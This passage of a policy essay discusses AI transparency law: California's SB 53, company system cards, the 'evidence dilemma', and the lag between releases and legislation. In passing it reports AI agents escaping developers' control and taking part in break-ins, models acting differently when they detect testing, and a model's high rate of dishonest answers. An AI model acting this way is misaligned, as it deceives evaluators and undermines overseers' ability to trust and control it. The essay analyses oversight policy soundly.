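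California's legislators also removed several provisions to satisfy opponents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists among the removed provisions independent audits from 2030, public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models, and whistleblower protection for contractors. Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Much of the remaining bill matched what leading companies already did, while the audits would have gone well beyond it.

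Voluntary disclosure may therefore make a legal duty easier to pass but also limit how far the law goes. When critics complain that a framework is too burdensome, legislators can point to companies that already have one, but they could not do the same for audits. California's recommendations of November 2026 would restore outside checks and protection for contractors, but they came only after a summer of break-ins had changed the politics.

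### The evidence dilemma

Newsom's experts had to advise on dangers that had mostly not yet caused harm. Bommasani and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. If officials act early, their rules may be ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden jump in AI capabilities could leave society unprepared or make harm impossible to prevent.

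The California report recommends policies that produce evidence, such as public reporting, protection for outside researchers and a system for reporting harmful events. Officials could then learn about the risks before deciding whether to impose stricter rules.

An invented example shows what that information could be worth. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion and would prevent $40 billion of harm if a suspected danger is real. Officials think there is a 20% chance that it is. The expected benefit is $8 billion, so they reject the rule. If disclosures reveal the truth in time, officials adopt the rule only when they need it, for an expected gain of

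*0.2 × (40 − 10) = $6 billion*

If half the harm occurs before the evidence arrives, the gain falls to 0.2 × (20 − 10), or $2 billion. If three-quarters occurs first, the rule would prevent only as much harm as it costs, so the information is worth nothing.

Waiting for disclosures can also be a mistake. If the chance of danger is 50%, acting at once has an expected gain of $10 billion. Waiting until half the harm has occurred would reduce the expected gain to $5 billion, even though officials would then know whether they needed the rule.

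The California report supports early action with examples from history. Computer scientists were warning about weak security by the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, compromised 5–10% of machines on the internet within a day, but many weaknesses persisted as the network became commercial. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, yet the first US regulation, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packs. Tobacco companies publicly cast doubt on the danger even though their own research had confirmed it.

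Bommasani and colleagues say they are not suggesting that AI companies have the same motives. A larger problem is that the danger turned out to be real in each of their main cases, including climate change. The cases show the harm caused by waiting, so we can learn little from them about how often early rules turn out to be unnecessary.

### Tracing a rule to a disclosed fact

The link between disclosure and later rules is clearest in the case of system cards and SB 53. In February 2025, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that its next model might well need ASL-3 safeguards. In April, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The California report cited all three disclosures in June and concluded that the evidence of risk had grown since its March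 draft.

Wiener quoted that conclusion three weeks later when he announced the expanded bill, and the Legislature cited the report in SB 53. So by September, lawmakers had made disclosures from the spring part of the case for a law.

However, the disclosures may not have changed the law. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January, before these cards appeared, and nothing in its final text depends on their findings. For example, it does not set a standard for safeguards against biological misuse. The cards did give lawmakers a reason to require frameworks like the ones companies already had.

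Companies' omissions may have influenced later rules as much as their disclosures did. The California report called for more transparency partly because research had found systemic opacity in the industry. Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's lead writers, had also worked on the transparency index. The lack of disclosure by some companies thus helped justify requiring it from all large ones.

The timing of a model card also affects its influence on policy. The California report cited Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which disclosed that the model had triggered an early warning for cyberattacks. If Google had waited until July, the report could not have cited the finding.

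California's November 2026 recommendations are more directly linked to disclosed facts. They would widen SB 53's definition of a critical incident, which did not cover most of that summer's break-ins. If the Legislature adopts the change, it will fix a gap that OpenAI and Anthropic helped expose.

### Setting habits while the industry is young

Companies might also form good habits before disclosure becomes difficult. In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues propose that AI developers publish regular reports in a common format while the industry is "still nascent". They base the idea on the experience of social media companies, which began reporting only after outsiders had documented problems.

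In 2010, Google started publishing reports on government requests for user data and content removal. Six companies published such reports in 2012. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance in 2013, the number rose to more than 60 by 2015 and reached 88 by 2021. New voluntary reporting by the major platforms has since declined steeply, and X has stopped updating its transparency site.

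The social media reports put information in one place under predictable headings, and the best ones explained it. But each company chose what to include and how to calculate it, so readers could not easily compare companies or tell what was missing. Bommasani and colleagues want AI reports to avoid these faults. Someone other than the developer would specify the contents, and companies would use standard measures and explain how they calculate them. The proposal lists 100 items to report, 57 of which appeared in none of the six government policies they examined.

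Choosing a common format early makes sense because each company that builds its own reporting system gains another reason to resist a shared one. But the social media record gives little reason to expect early voluntary disclosure to last. Companies joined after a scandal, and their interest later faded. AI developers' cooperation with the transparency index fell within about a year.

Legal requirements did more than voluntary reporting to make social media reports useful. In the first reports required by the European Union's Digital Services Act, X disclosed that it had over 2,000 content moderators whose primary language was English but no more than two for Polish or Dutch. The voluntary reports still helped, because European officials drew on a decade of experience with them when deciding which figures to require.

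Early disclosure practices can also entrench the wrong form of disclosure. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Attaching requirements to model releases has…*, accepts that system cards are established but thinks other approaches would be considerably better. SB 53 has already given system cards legal weight by letting developers publish one in place of a separate release report, even though their staff may start using a model months before its release.

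### Why system cards might get worse

AI developers will likely have more to lose by being candid as their models become more dangerous. A company that wants to claim its model is safe will have more to hide. Governments will be more willing to intervene, and a company close to winning a race will lose more by stopping. Such a company might mislead its own government to avoid regulation, foreign governments to avoid a military response, and its staff to avoid a revolt.

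Suppose, with invented figures, that an honest card raises the chance of a government-ordered halt by 10 percentage points. The expected cost of honesty is then $20 million if a halt would cost the company $200 million, and $500 million if a halt would cost it $5 billion. The maximum fine for violating SB 53 would be $1 million in either case.

Misleading cards may also become harder to spot. Companies will have more technical secrets to protect, so they may rely more on evidence that outsiders cannot see. If progress speeds up, critics will have less time to examine a card before the model could cause serious harm. Staff may also let AI systems write the cards before those systems can do it well.

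Other changes could improve the cards. AI systems could repeat experiments and read many more test transcripts than people can. Governments, rivals and researchers will also have more reason to check the results, which could persuade companies to spend more on getting them right.

Developers' conduct so far partly supports the pessimistic view. xAI removed its cybersecurity thresholds soon after a model exceeded them, Google did not disclose its break-ins until a newspaper reported them, and OpenAI did not give California investigators details of every case in which it had lost control of agents.

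Yet some developers have disclosed more as the stakes rose. OpenAI took only a day to announce that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, although this invited restrictions. A month after publishing its first account of its own break-ins, Anthropic published a harsher one. These disclosures are hard to reconcile with a steady decline in candor, although a company that successfully misled everyone would also appear candid.

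Cards can mislead even when developers write them honestly. Redwood Research, which studies ways to keep AI systems under control, thinks current tests for misalignment are less reliable than developers make them sound. One reason is that models can probably tell when they are being tested. A reassuring published result could therefore leave both the developer's staff and lawmakers less worried about the next model than they should be.

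### Is a poor card better than none?

A flawed card at least gives critics something to check. If they attack the company that published it and ignore a rival that published nothing, they reward secrecy and may lead the more open company to publish less. Critics could reduce this risk by asking every developer the same questions. For example, when one developer admits a mistake in training, critics could ask its rivals whether they made it too.

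xAI's experience gives this argument some support. Critics could object to Grok Code Fast 1's high rate of dishonest answers only because xAI had published it, and the company continued to release model cards afterward. But this is only one company, and its later cards do not show how it would have responded to much heavier criticism.

A poor model card can also do more harm than publishing nothing if readers trust it and nobody checks it. A buyer who sees a good but misleading jailbreak score may skip a test they might have run if no score had been published. The case for publishing a flawed card therefore depends on critics having the time and access to find the flaws. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish something at release, so companies in California are mostly left to choose between a thorough card and a thin one.

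### When a law arrives too late

Developers release new models much faster than governments pass new laws. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November 2026, about two and a half months apart. At that pace, a developer would release about six versions in the 16 months between the Seoul commitments and SB 53, and about ten in the 26 months between the White House commitments and SB 53. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, more than 41 months after the White House commitments.

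SB 53 can still be useful after a model is replaced, because it also applies to the frontier models that come next. The delay matters if much of the danger comes before the law does. If a given amount of risk is spread evenly over ten years, a law that takes 26 months comes too late for about 22% of it. If faster progress concentrates the same risk in three years, the law comes too late for about 72%. The loss is worst when the harm is irreversible, such as the release of dangerous model weights.

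AI could widen the gap by speeding up its own development. If it compressed two years of progress into one, the rate used in Anthropic's threshold for automated research, a 26-month delay would cover as much progress as 52 months did before.

When AI progresses quickly, the near-term and long-run effects of disclosure can also overlap. If a much more dangerous model arrives eight months after a disclosure, a rule adopted within six months would reduce risk in the near term, even though it governs a future model. California has acted about that quickly when preparatory work had already been done. SB 53 became law less than four months after the California report, partly because Wiener already had a bill and companies had already written frameworks. In 2026, Newsom ordered new recommendations 59 days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, and the state released them 61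 days later, though the Legislature still has to act on them.

Lawmakers could make later updates faster by letting a regulator change parts of the law. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. Under the final version, the Department of Technology recommends changes each year from 2027, but they take effect only if the Legislature passes them. This gives the Legislature more control, but a definition could stay out of date for another year or more.

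Company frameworks can change much faster than laws. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a developer that learned from an incident in July could make a stricter promise legally binding in August, or weaken an existing promise just as quickly.
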